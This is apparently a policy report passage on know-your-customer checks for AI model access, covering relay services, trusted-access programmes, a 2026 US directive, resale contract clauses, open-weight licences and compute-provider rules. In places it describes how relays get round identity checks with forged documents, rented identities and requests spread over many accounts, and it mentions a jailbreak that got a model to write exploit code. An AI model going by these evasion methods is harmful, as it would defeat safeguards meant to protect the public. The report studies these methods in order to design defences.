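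Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists ownership records among what a business must provide, though OpenAI's risk screening may cover ownership and Anthropic can look up a registration number. Anthropic bars customers controlled from regions it doesn't serve, but a registration number won't always reveal who controls a company. Even the US government has no complete list of owners, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its registry.

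Trusted access programmes involve much more checking. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, building exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
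| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, after a review with the US government | Up to 25 |

A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs at least a year's registration, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. A professional record like this would be much harder for a criminal to borrow than a passport. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile.

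Anthropic also considers who will benefit from the work. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed reasons for refusing an organisation, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. Anthropic is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Checking who owns an organisation would not reveal this problem, because a contractor with unobjectionable owners can still work for a client the developer would refuse.

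Anthropic normally keeps an approved organisation's data so that it can monitor for misuse. But organisations that already have an exemption from data retention can use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic's filters can still check those requests as they arrive, but the company gives up much of the evidence it would need to compare months of conduct with the organisation's stated purpose.

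Organisations that apply to Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, must guarantee that their application is true and keep it up to date. OpenAI's terms treat false information as a serious breach, to which the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, OpenAI asks applicants for a purpose consistent with their institution's mission. This should make access easier to get for a university virology lab than for a software company that has only recently taken up virology. The institution must put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. Anthropic's programme is at an earlier stage. According to *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic's Fable models block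 professional biology queries, and the company has enrolled the first participants in an access programme it is setting up with the US government.

No general US or EU law requires a developer to run these checks before selling access to a model. Anthropic says its identity checks help it meet legal obligations, but doesn't name them. US sanctions law is probably one, since it can penalise a company for serving a sanctioned customer even if the company didn't know who the customer was. This gives developers a strong reason to screen customers' names, but they can choose how to do it.

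### What an account costs a relay

KYC checks should hurt relay services more than most customers, because a relay constantly needs new accounts to replace the ones it loses. For each dollar of usage, measured at official prices, a relay's cost is

$$c + \frac{a}{V}$$

where c is what it pays for the usage, a is the cost of obtaining an account, and V is the usage it draws from the account before the developer suspends it. Identity checks raise a, and better detection lowers V. With invented numbers, the accounts add this much to each dollar of usage:

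| | V = $400 | V = $200 |
|---|---|---|
| a = $20 | 5 cents | 10 cents |
| a = $60 | 15 cents | 30 cents |

From a starting cost of 5 cents, tripling the price of an account adds 10 cents, and halving its useful life adds 5. Doing both adds 25 cents rather than 15, because the relay has to buy twice as many accounts at three times the price. A developer raises the relay's costs much less if it checks identities carefully but rarely detects reselling, or if it bans accounts quickly but lets anyone open another.

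A check can raise a relay's costs without stopping every fake. If each attempt with a forged document costs the relay $15 and one attempt in four succeeds, an account costs $60 on average.

Relays typically charge about 15 cents for a dollar's worth of tokens. If c is 10 cents, again an invented figure, a relay breaks even at that price in the cheapest case. In the most expensive case, its costs rise to 40 cents, so it would have to raise its price, and some students would switch to a domestic model. But 40 cents is far below the official price of a dollar, and a company that can't buy officially might pay more than a dollar. With V at $200, an account would have to cost more than $180 before the relay's costs exceeded the official price.

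The relay can also change V. If it spreads requests over more accounts so that each looks ordinary, it uses each account less per day but may keep it for much longer. Detection therefore has to reduce an account's total usage before suspension, which a low daily limit may not do.

The model doesn't fit every kind of misuse. A thief who runs up $1 million in charges on a stolen key never faces an identity check, and has a V so large that a/V is almost zero. Someone who wants one dangerous answer needs only one account and doesn't care how long it lasts. For that person, $60 is a trivial cost, so the developer has to withhold the capability from ordinary accounts.

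### The relay trade after identity checks

Relays kept operating after the new checks began. Qian wrote in May 2026 that tokens were still on sale at about 10% of the official price, weeks after Anthropic started asking for ID. She described sellers who could use AI to forge documents or imitate a live face. Researchers were still finding thousands of relays in late summer, and in October the Korean columnist 안 also wrote about prices of 10%.

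If identity checks had made accounts much more expensive, relay prices should have risen. The steady discount suggests that the checks had little effect on costs, but it isn't conclusive. Relays can absorb higher costs by secretly serving a cheaper model or selling customers' records. They could also have relied on accounts opened before April, or on accounts whose holders Anthropic never asked for ID. Qian reports that she could still use Claude from mainland China through a virtual private network without triggering the check. A determined relay operator could presumably avoid it too.

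*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) shows how a developer could measure the effect properly. The researchers bought 4,695 Google accounts from illicit sellers over ten months. The market price fell by 30–40% while sellers exploited cheap phone numbers, until Google penalised verifications from the most abused carriers. An AI developer could estimate *a* through similar test purchases, and calculate *V* from its own records by adding up what each banned reseller account used before suspension. If it published both figures, outsiders would learn far more than they would from the number of accounts it banned.

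### What banks' checks achieve

Banks have had much longer to make KYC work, and critics think it has achieved little. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. He measured success mainly by money recovered, which leaves out crimes people didn't attempt because they couldn't safely bank the proceeds, but that omission probably doesn't explain a hundredfold gap. Europol found in 2017 that only about 10% of the suspicious transaction reports filed in the EU led to further investigation.

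These checks are particularly weak at finding the beneficial owner. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies, and emailed more than 3,700 firms that provide this service. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification. Ostrel could put an anonymous company between itself and its Singapore subsidiary.

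Comparing a customer's conduct with their stated purpose should work better for AI developers than for banks, because a developer can often read exactly what the customer asked for. A bank sees that a customer sent $9,000 to a firm in Cyprus, but usually not what the customer got for it. However, a developer can't take back an answer, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze or recover money.

Know-your-customer checks can also shut out honest customers. Some banks have closed the accounts of whole groups, such as money-transfer companies and charities in conflict zones, because checking those customers cost more than their business was worth. A developer could easily treat independent researchers in small countries the same way.

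### The June 2026 directive

The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two Claude models depended on Anthropic checking users' nationality, which it had no means of doing. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the order imposed a licence requirement and that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

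Lutnick didn't explain the danger, though he cited rules meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied the same day by disabling both models for everyone.

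The concern had come from researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic found that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the discovery, but it named the models, which made its claim easier for others to check.

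In another letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. By then Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and Lutnick had decided the safeguards were adequate. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

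Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, again citing an evaluation of diversion risks, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and hadn't needed one.

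Access resumed after Anthropic changed a filter and negotiated with the government, but Anthropic never had to show that it could tell Americans from foreigners.

### Why nationality is so hard to check

An ID check like Anthropic's would not have shown which users the order covered, even if every user had passed one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order's definition covers people who are neither citizens nor lawful permanent residents of the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card could have kept using Fable 5, while a British engineer in Ohio on a temporary work visa could not. A passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card, and Anthropic also accepts driver's licences, which generally don't show citizenship.

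Business accounts are even harder to check because Anthropic's customer is the company, while the users are its staff and contractors. Anthropic would have needed every customer to know who triggered each request, including requests sent by automated tools, and whether that person was a citizen or lawful resident.

The letter of 26 June avoided most of this by approving organisations together with their foreign employees. A developer can vet an organisation once and make it responsible for its staff, as in the trusted access programmes. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Approving organisations is practical for a few hundred customers but would be very slow for a public product like Fable 5, which Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions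 of people.

The order also had an uncertain legal basis. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. The government's best reply may be that users can copy a model through distillation, so access eventually gives them the technology. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because engineers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

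One Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, but the withdrawal did not settle whether the department could issue a similar order for another model.

### Privacy and anonymity

Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds users' IDs and selfies. Anthropic can view the records, for example to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy the images or use them for training. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported that some users still worried about storage. Once a developer has verified an account, it can also connect a legal name to everything that person asked, perhaps including questions about an illness or an unpopular political cause. That connection may be more sensitive than the images, and a thief or a hostile government could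 want it more.

American civil liberties groups have raised similar objections to a bill requiring age checks for chatbots. Ashkhen Kazaryan of The Future of Free Speech argues that mandatory ID burdens the speech of adults as well as minors, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids*. A KYC rule that required ID for all use of a model would have the same problem. The objection is much weaker when a developer asks for ID only from people who want help building exploits, since everyone else can still use the model without showing ID.

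Developers could also collect less personal information. Some digital driver's licences can confirm a single fact, such as the holder's age, without revealing the rest of the document. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI accepts them, possibly for fear of fraud. Both require a physical document, so they or their partners see more than some checks require.

### Legitimate researchers who fail the check

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, so it is little help to a biologist at a small college. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme accepts individuals only in its lowest tier, however skilled they are.

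Checks also reject people without a stated reason. OpenAI won't manually override a verification result or explain a particular decision. In a post on the company's forum, *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user complained that OpenAI still denied access after the ID check succeeded in August 2025. The user's team began looking at competitors. OpenAI may have had a good reason for the denial, but if it was a mistake, the user had no way to correct it.

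Even a fairly accurate check can turn away many more honest applicants than malicious ones. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 applicants are malicious, and that the check rejects 80% of them but also 3% of the honest ones. It would turn away 16 malicious applicants and about 300 honest ones. That trade-off might be reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it would be a poor one for a coding assistant.

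Developers reply that rejected applicants keep the access they already had. Anthropic also lets them reapply after seven days and aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. These protections help someone whose paperwork was incomplete, but not a researcher rejected because of their country. A university or security firm could sponsor such a researcher and risk losing its own access if they misused the model, much as the organisations on Lutnick's list could vouch for their foreign staff.

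### Rented identities and less safe services

When forgery fails, relay suppliers can pay a real person to pass the check. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete verification in person. Her sources were informal conversations and desk research, so the scale is unknown. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that verified people by scanning their eyes, faced a similar problem earlier. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold on the black market for under $30.

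The people recruited may not understand that someone can later use their face and documents to open a bank account or take out a loan, and that they may then have to deal with the police or the debt. Developers don't intend this harm, but stricter checks contribute to it by increasing the demand for other people's identities.

OpenAI's limit of one account per person makes each rented identity less useful to a relay. Asking for another selfie at unpredictable times would help more, because the supplier would have to keep finding the person it had paid. But it would annoy honest customers, so developers should probably save it for accounts that look suspicious. They could also let people check whether someone has opened an account in their name.

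Some honest users will go elsewhere to avoid a check. A programmer who doesn't want to show a passport might buy from a relay, whose operator can read and sell everything the programmer sends. A security researcher might switch to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards and no developer watching for misuse. This is another reason to keep ordinary features free of ID checks, but it doesn't justify giving everyone the sensitive ones. If Ostrel can't pass a check for help with exploits, it may well download an open-weight model instead, but those models are still less capable than Mythos 5 at the hardest security work.

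## Contract and licence clauses that bind later users

A developer can't check everyone who uses its model, but it can use a downstream-use clause to make its customers responsible for their own users. This contract or licence term limits what later users may do, and each customer must pass it on to its own users.

### How the clause passes from one user to the next

Suppose a gateway buys access to a model from its developer and resells it to the maker of a coding tool, which sells subscriptions to the Singapore subsidiary of Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company. The developer bars companies controlled from Ostrel's region and requires the gateway to impose the same ban. The gateway writes the ban into its contract with the toolmaker, which writes it into the subsidiary's contract. Each buyer makes a promise only to the company that sold it access.

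Real chains can be just as long. Zed's *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), which apply to users of its code editor, link to the policies of seven other companies, including the gateway OpenRouter, which requires users to follow the terms of each model they choose. Knack (2026), which sells software for building business apps, also passes on Anthropic's policy on supported regions. People who use the apps that Knack's customers build may never see that policy.

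A contract generally binds only the parties that agreed to it. If the toolmaker leaves the ban out of its contract with Ostrel's subsidiary, the subsidiary is not bound by it, and the developer can complain only to the gateway. If the gateway and the toolmaker each pass the terms on correctly 90% of the time, about one user in five has a contract without them. The subsidiary's contract could name the developer as a third-party beneficiary with a right to enforce the ban directly, but the developer would still have to discover the breach.

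That is difficult because the developer sees only the gateway's account. The toolmaker knows the subsidiary's name but may not know who owns it, and it could lose a paying customer by asking.

A developer that learns of the breach may still have no remedy except closing the gateway's account, which would also cut off thousands of innocent customers. The gateway knows this, so the threat to do so is weak unless the breach is serious. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement gave it a narrower option, which was to ask a customer to suspend one end user's account and to suspend that user's account directly if the customer didn't.

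### What the sellers' terms require

Developers let customers build products on their models, so a ban on resale has to distinguish selling those products from reselling access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to "resell the Services except as expressly approved". The terms took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*.

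OpenAI's May 2025 agreement banned customers from reselling or leasing their accounts and from buying, selling or transferring API keys. OpenAI updated the agreement that December, according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms. An April 2026 version for US government buyers, available through the reseller Carahsoft, keeps the ban on trading keys. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) also prohibit selling prepaid credits.

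Google's ban is easy to miss. In *Confirming resale/reseller policy scope for the Gemini API*, Luke asked Google whether he could hold a Gemini key himself and charge users a markup. He had found only a ban on reselling answers that draw on Google Search, which is the only express resale ban in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026). But customers must also accept Google's general API terms (2021), written before Gemini existed, which forbid sublicensing an API or offering others a product that "functions substantially the same". His plan looks very close to that. Someone trying to comply can overlook this rule, so Google should state it in the Gemini terms.

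Customers who buy a model through a cloud marketplace may still have to accept the developer's terms. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic is the seller of Claude there, and buyers accept a version of Anthropic's terms dated 18 August 2025. According to the AWS partner blog, approved partners can also resell Bedrock, including OpenAI's models. A reseller is therefore not necessarily a relay service, so customers need a way to check whether a seller has permission.

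OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) contain the most explicit downstream-use clause of the five. A customer must ensure that its own users and customers follow each model's terms, and is responsible for their violations. The customer may build OpenRouter into a product but may not resell API access.

The same terms make OpenRouter's customers "solely responsible" for reviewing each model's terms, so Ostrel's subsidiary would have to work out that Anthropic bars it and then choose not to use Anthropic's models. OpenRouter tries to tell developers which country a request comes from but warns that it can't always do so accurately. Even if it correctly reported Singapore, that would not reveal that Ostrel owns the subsidiary.

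| Seller and date of terms | Resale | Passing on policies | Barred regions and owners | Checking compliance | Ending access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Only with approval | Customer's users must follow the usage policy | Unsupported regions; since September 2025, companies controlled from them | Customer must answer reasonable questions about its identity and use | Immediate suspension; termination usually with 30 days' notice |
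| OpenAI, May 2025, since replaced | No reselling accounts or trading keys | Customer answers for end users | Supported countries; no general ownership ban | OpenAI may use content to enforce its policies | Suspension; termination if a serious breach continues for 30 days |
| Google, November 2021 and March 2026 | No sublicensing | Customer must require users to comply | Available regions, for the customer's users too; no ownership test | Google may monitor use and test the customer's application | At any time, for any reason |
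| AWS, August 2025, for Claude | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms | Anthropic's terms |
| OpenRouter, August 2026 | No reselling API access | Customer must bind its users and customers | Whatever each model's developer bars | Customer must supply information and certifications on request | Automatic on breach, with unused credits lost |

Anthropic can tighten its regional rules without renegotiating this contract, because the contract incorporates its regions policy by reference. Anthropic added the ownership ban after both versions of its terms in the table were published. A business that copied the older policy into its customers' contracts, instead of linking to the current one, could still be passing on the old rule.

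OpenAI also makes customers "solely responsible" for complying with sanctions and export law, according to a clause captured in August 2026 and quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. The clause allocates blame between OpenAI and the customer, but a government can still investigate either one.

A narrow clause is easier to enforce than a promise to follow a whole policy. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require customers who generate synthetic voices to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to make their end users do the same. A listener who learns that a voice was synthetic can notice that the disclosure was missing, but nobody outside the chain of contracts can see that a user has an owner the terms prohibit.

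### Lawsuits and terminations

Developers do cut off customers that break their terms. In August 2025 WIRED reported that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching the ban on using it to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was industry standard. Anthropic knew who the customer was, and OpenAI was unlikely to come back under a false name. A relay operator may have opened its account under a false name and could do so again.

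Public lawsuits against resellers are much rarer. Microsoft's case against Storm-2139, which sold access through stolen keys, relied mainly on laws against computer fraud, copyright circumvention, trademark abuse and racketeering. It didn't test a resale clause, and no court appears to have enforced one against a relay operator in a published judgment. Some disputes may not be public, because Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter send most disputes to private arbitration.

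The small damages available also discourage lawsuits. Anthropic's terms generally cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. If a relay buys $400 of usage before Anthropic closes the account, damages for the breach could not exceed $400, which wouldn't pay for a day of a lawyer's time. The cap has exceptions, including for some claims by outsiders, and California law doesn't let a party limit its liability for its own fraud. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement was harsher. It didn't cap liability for wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could claim lost profits from a customer who sold keys.

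It is hard to measure how often developers enforce these clauses. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that ten leading developers had all published which uses they permitted and prohibited, but had said little about how they implemented those rules. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published many accounts of misuse, but those cover only selected cases.

### Open-weight licences and the Llama case

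The publisher of an open-weight model cannot close users' accounts, so it depends on the licence alone. If copyright protects the model's weights, a licence has one legal advantage over an ordinary contract, because someone who copies the weights outside its terms may be infringing copyright even if they never promised the publisher anything. Courts have enforced open-source software licences in this way. But it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, since a training program, not a human author, produces the numbers.

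Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 requires companies to get separate permission if their products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. It forbids military use and espionage, among other things. Anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence. The licence also withholds rights to the model from companies based in the European Union, though not from people there who use a finished product built on it.

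Alibaba published its Qwen3 models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell them for any purpose. The main conditions for redistributing a model are keeping the legal notices and marking any changes. AWS's service terms also apply to the Qwen models it sells on Bedrock, but not to copies downloaded elsewhere.

Chinese researchers, including some from the military, had already adapted one of Meta's models, an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters. They turned it into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Reuters reported in November 2024 on their paper, which had been published that June. Its six authors came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research body. They had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues, and the paper didn't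 establish that anyone used it in the field.

Meta said that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. Meta could terminate the researchers' licence, which would require them to delete the model, but it had no way to check that they did. To sue, Meta would have had to ask a Chinese court to act against the Chinese military, or ask an American court for an order that people in China would not obey.

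The licence probably had more effect on American defence companies, which have good legal and reputational reasons to wait for permission. Days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to the licence's ban on military use, allowing US national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, to use Llama. In September 2025 it extended the exception to several US allies in Europe and Asia.

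The Chinese military has since needed Llama less. In October 2025, Reuters found about a dozen Chinese military procurement notices from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, whose R1 model has a permissive licence. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without downloadable weights.

Licences work better on businesses that sell openly. Under Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name. In March 2026, people asked why the name was missing from Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Kimi. Moonshot replied that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial arrangement with a hosting company. Cursor's maker admitted it should have mentioned the base model from the start.

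### What the EU AI Act requires along the chain

The EU AI Act adds legal duties that no contract can waive. Since 2 August 2025, a company that offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it for "downstream providers", the businesses that build the model into their own systems. The documentation covers the model's capabilities and limits, and any acceptable use policy. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

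The developer therefore has to tell the toolmaker about its use restrictions, but the Act doesn't require the developer to check that the toolmaker passes them on. Publishers of open models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ computing operations in training. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence like Llama's is too restrictive to qualify for the exemption. Meta can therefore have more paperwork than Alibaba has for a similar model, because Meta limits how its model may be used.

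Someone who modifies a model can become its provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the original training compute:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}$$

A small adaptation like ChatBIT would fall far below this threshold, but Composer 2 might exceed it. A Cursor employee said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, the rest was about three times the computing used for the base model, or nine times the threshold, and Cursor's maker would probably count as a model provider in the EU. Its duties would cover only its own changes.

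A different rule applies to distributors, and only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A distributor takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A firm that sold a general chatbot as a tool for rejecting job applicants would take on these duties. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

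None of these duties is aimed at unauthorised resale. A relay that forwards requests doesn't modify the model, and one that serves only customers in China is outside the Act. Under a duty that has applied since August 2026, a relay that sells a chatbot under its own brand in Europe may have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but it could do so and keep reselling.

The Act may still apply to resale indirectly. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, and the EU's voluntary code of practice lists limiting access to vetted users as one possible safeguard. If a developer relies on vetting to keep a dangerous capability from the public, the Commission could reasonably ask how the developer stops vetted customers from reselling access.

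### Whether intermediaries should be liable

A legislature could make a gateway or reseller pay for harm it could have prevented. The economic case is that the gateway is often the cheapest place to stop misuse, because it knows its customer and the developer doesn't. A check is worth making when

$$B < \Delta p \times L$$

where B is its cost, Δp is the reduction in the probability of harm, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose a check on business customers costs a gateway $200,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $50 million attack from 2% to 1%. It prevents $500,000 of expected harm. A gateway that bears none of the harm saves $200,000 by skipping the check, but one that is liable for the harm would make it.

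Liability would also give a gateway a reason to enforce the clauses it now mostly passes along. A toolmaker in the middle of a chain could no longer protect itself just by linking to seven policies.

By the same reasoning, liability can lead a gateway to drop customers that are worth serving. Suppose a small customer earns the gateway $50 a year, gets $2,000 of value from the service, and has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 million of harm. Its expected harm is $100, so serving it benefits society. But a gateway liable for all harm would expect to lose $50 by serving it, and would refuse. Gateways would drop researchers and small firms in unfamiliar countries first. They might also start reading and storing prompts that they now leave alone.

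Making gateways liable only for negligence avoids much of this problem, because a gateway that makes reasonable checks owes nothing when a customer deceives it. Courts or regulators would have to define reasonable checks for an industry whose risks change with every model. They would also have to decide whether a gateway "could have prevented" a harm when the user had split the task among several models and each request looked innocent.

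Existing US law is of little help. In March 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Cox v. Sony* that an internet provider isn't liable for customers' copyright infringement merely because it knew about the infringement and kept serving them. The ruling concerns copyright, but it suggests that courts won't readily impose a broad duty on AI gateways without legislation.

A sensible law would first target sellers that ignore a specific warning about a customer, or that advertise access to people the developer has barred. It could protect sellers that verify business customers, keep basic records and act promptly on warnings. It would do little against anonymous relay operators, who have few assets a court can reach. If complying with these duties cost too much, lawful sellers would lose customers to those relays.

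### How reexport rules differ

A controlled American item generally stays under US export law wherever it goes, whether or not each seller included a contract clause saying so. Sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, which can need a US licence just as the original export did. The rules also cover some foreign products that contain enough controlled American parts or were made with certain American technology.

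Suppose an American company lawfully sells a controlled chip to a distributor in Singapore, which resells it to Ostrel. If sales to Ostrel's region require a licence, the distributor needs one even if its purchase contract didn't cover resale. The US government can prosecute wilful violations, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and can forbid American companies from supplying the distributor. A developer has no comparable powers against a customer that breaks a resale clause.

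The government has to find a violation before it can use these powers, and it may be unable to arrest a distributor abroad. The rules also generally exclude publicly available software and technology, so the ChatBIT researchers could download Llama without an export licence.

These rules are poorly suited to restricted model access. Lawyers dispute whether remote use is an export at all, and an ordinary answer about a card terminal's software isn't usually a controlled item. Once Ostrel has the answer, there is no chip or file whose later transfer export law could control. A model trained in another country on thousands of such answers, using foreign chips, might also fall outside the rules, even though most of what it learned came from an American model.

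## Duties on compute providers

A company can run a copied or downloaded model without the developer's permission, but it needs chips, and many companies rent theirs. The compute provider may be the only other business that knows the company is running a large model.

### What a compute provider can see

A provider knows who its customer claims to be, how the customer pays, which chips it rents, how many and for how long. It can also measure the chips' electricity use and the volume of data going in and out. From these records it can estimate how much computing a customer did:

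$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

Here n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed, u is the share of that speed the customer's software achieves, and t is the time. Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A customer who runs 1,000 of them at 40% of peak speed for 30 days does about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk.

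Compute providers have difficulty seeing what customers use rented machines for. The customer installs its own software, can encrypt its data, and usually has a contract that stops the provider from inspecting either. A provider can sometimes distinguish training a model from using it to answer requests, because training keeps many closely connected chips busy for weeks, while answering requests produces a more uneven load. But it can't tell from electricity use whether a model is writing malware or product descriptions. Providers can see more on services such as Amazon's Bedrock, where the cloud company runs the model itself.

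Governments are interested in compute providers mainly because large-scale computing is hard to hide and hard to do without. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips, and only a few companies design good ones.

### The first proposals

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require providers to keep records, report high-risk customers, and check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power for frontier AI development. The government would set the threshold with industry and adjust it over time, so that the rules would have little effect on ordinary customers.

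Egan and Heim argued that requiring providers to check their customers would be more precise than restricting chip sales. A provider can limit how much computing a customer gets and end access at any time, whereas a government can't take back an exported chip. They also wanted other countries to adopt similar schemes, since a customer that fails one country's check can rent in another.

Their proposal adapted an older idea. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify foreign customers, because hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement to report large training runs.

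In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to make sure their foreign resellers did the same, and stop dealing with resellers that didn't. If a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had 15 days to report it. The identity checks would have applied to accounts of any size, even a foreign customer renting one cheap server.

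The Commerce Department took comments on the proposed rule until April 2024 but didn't finish it before Biden left office. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, which removed the basis for the training reports. Trump's own 2021 order remained in effect, but no final rule appears to have followed from it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a few days before Biden left office, his Commerce Department published a very different rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. The United States and 18 allies faced few limits, arms-embargoed countries such as China remained largely barred, and most others got a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models.

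Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Industry and allied governments protested, and that month the Trump administration announced it wouldn't enforce the rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied.

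Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they couldn't import. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

On 31 May 2026, the bureau confirmed that selling advanced chips to any company with a Chinese ultimate parent required a licence, wherever that company was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Trump officials disputed whether such sales had ever been exempt. Because the guidance covered only sales, a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner could still buy the chips and rent them to a Chinese company's subsidiary.

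### What is known about Megaspeed

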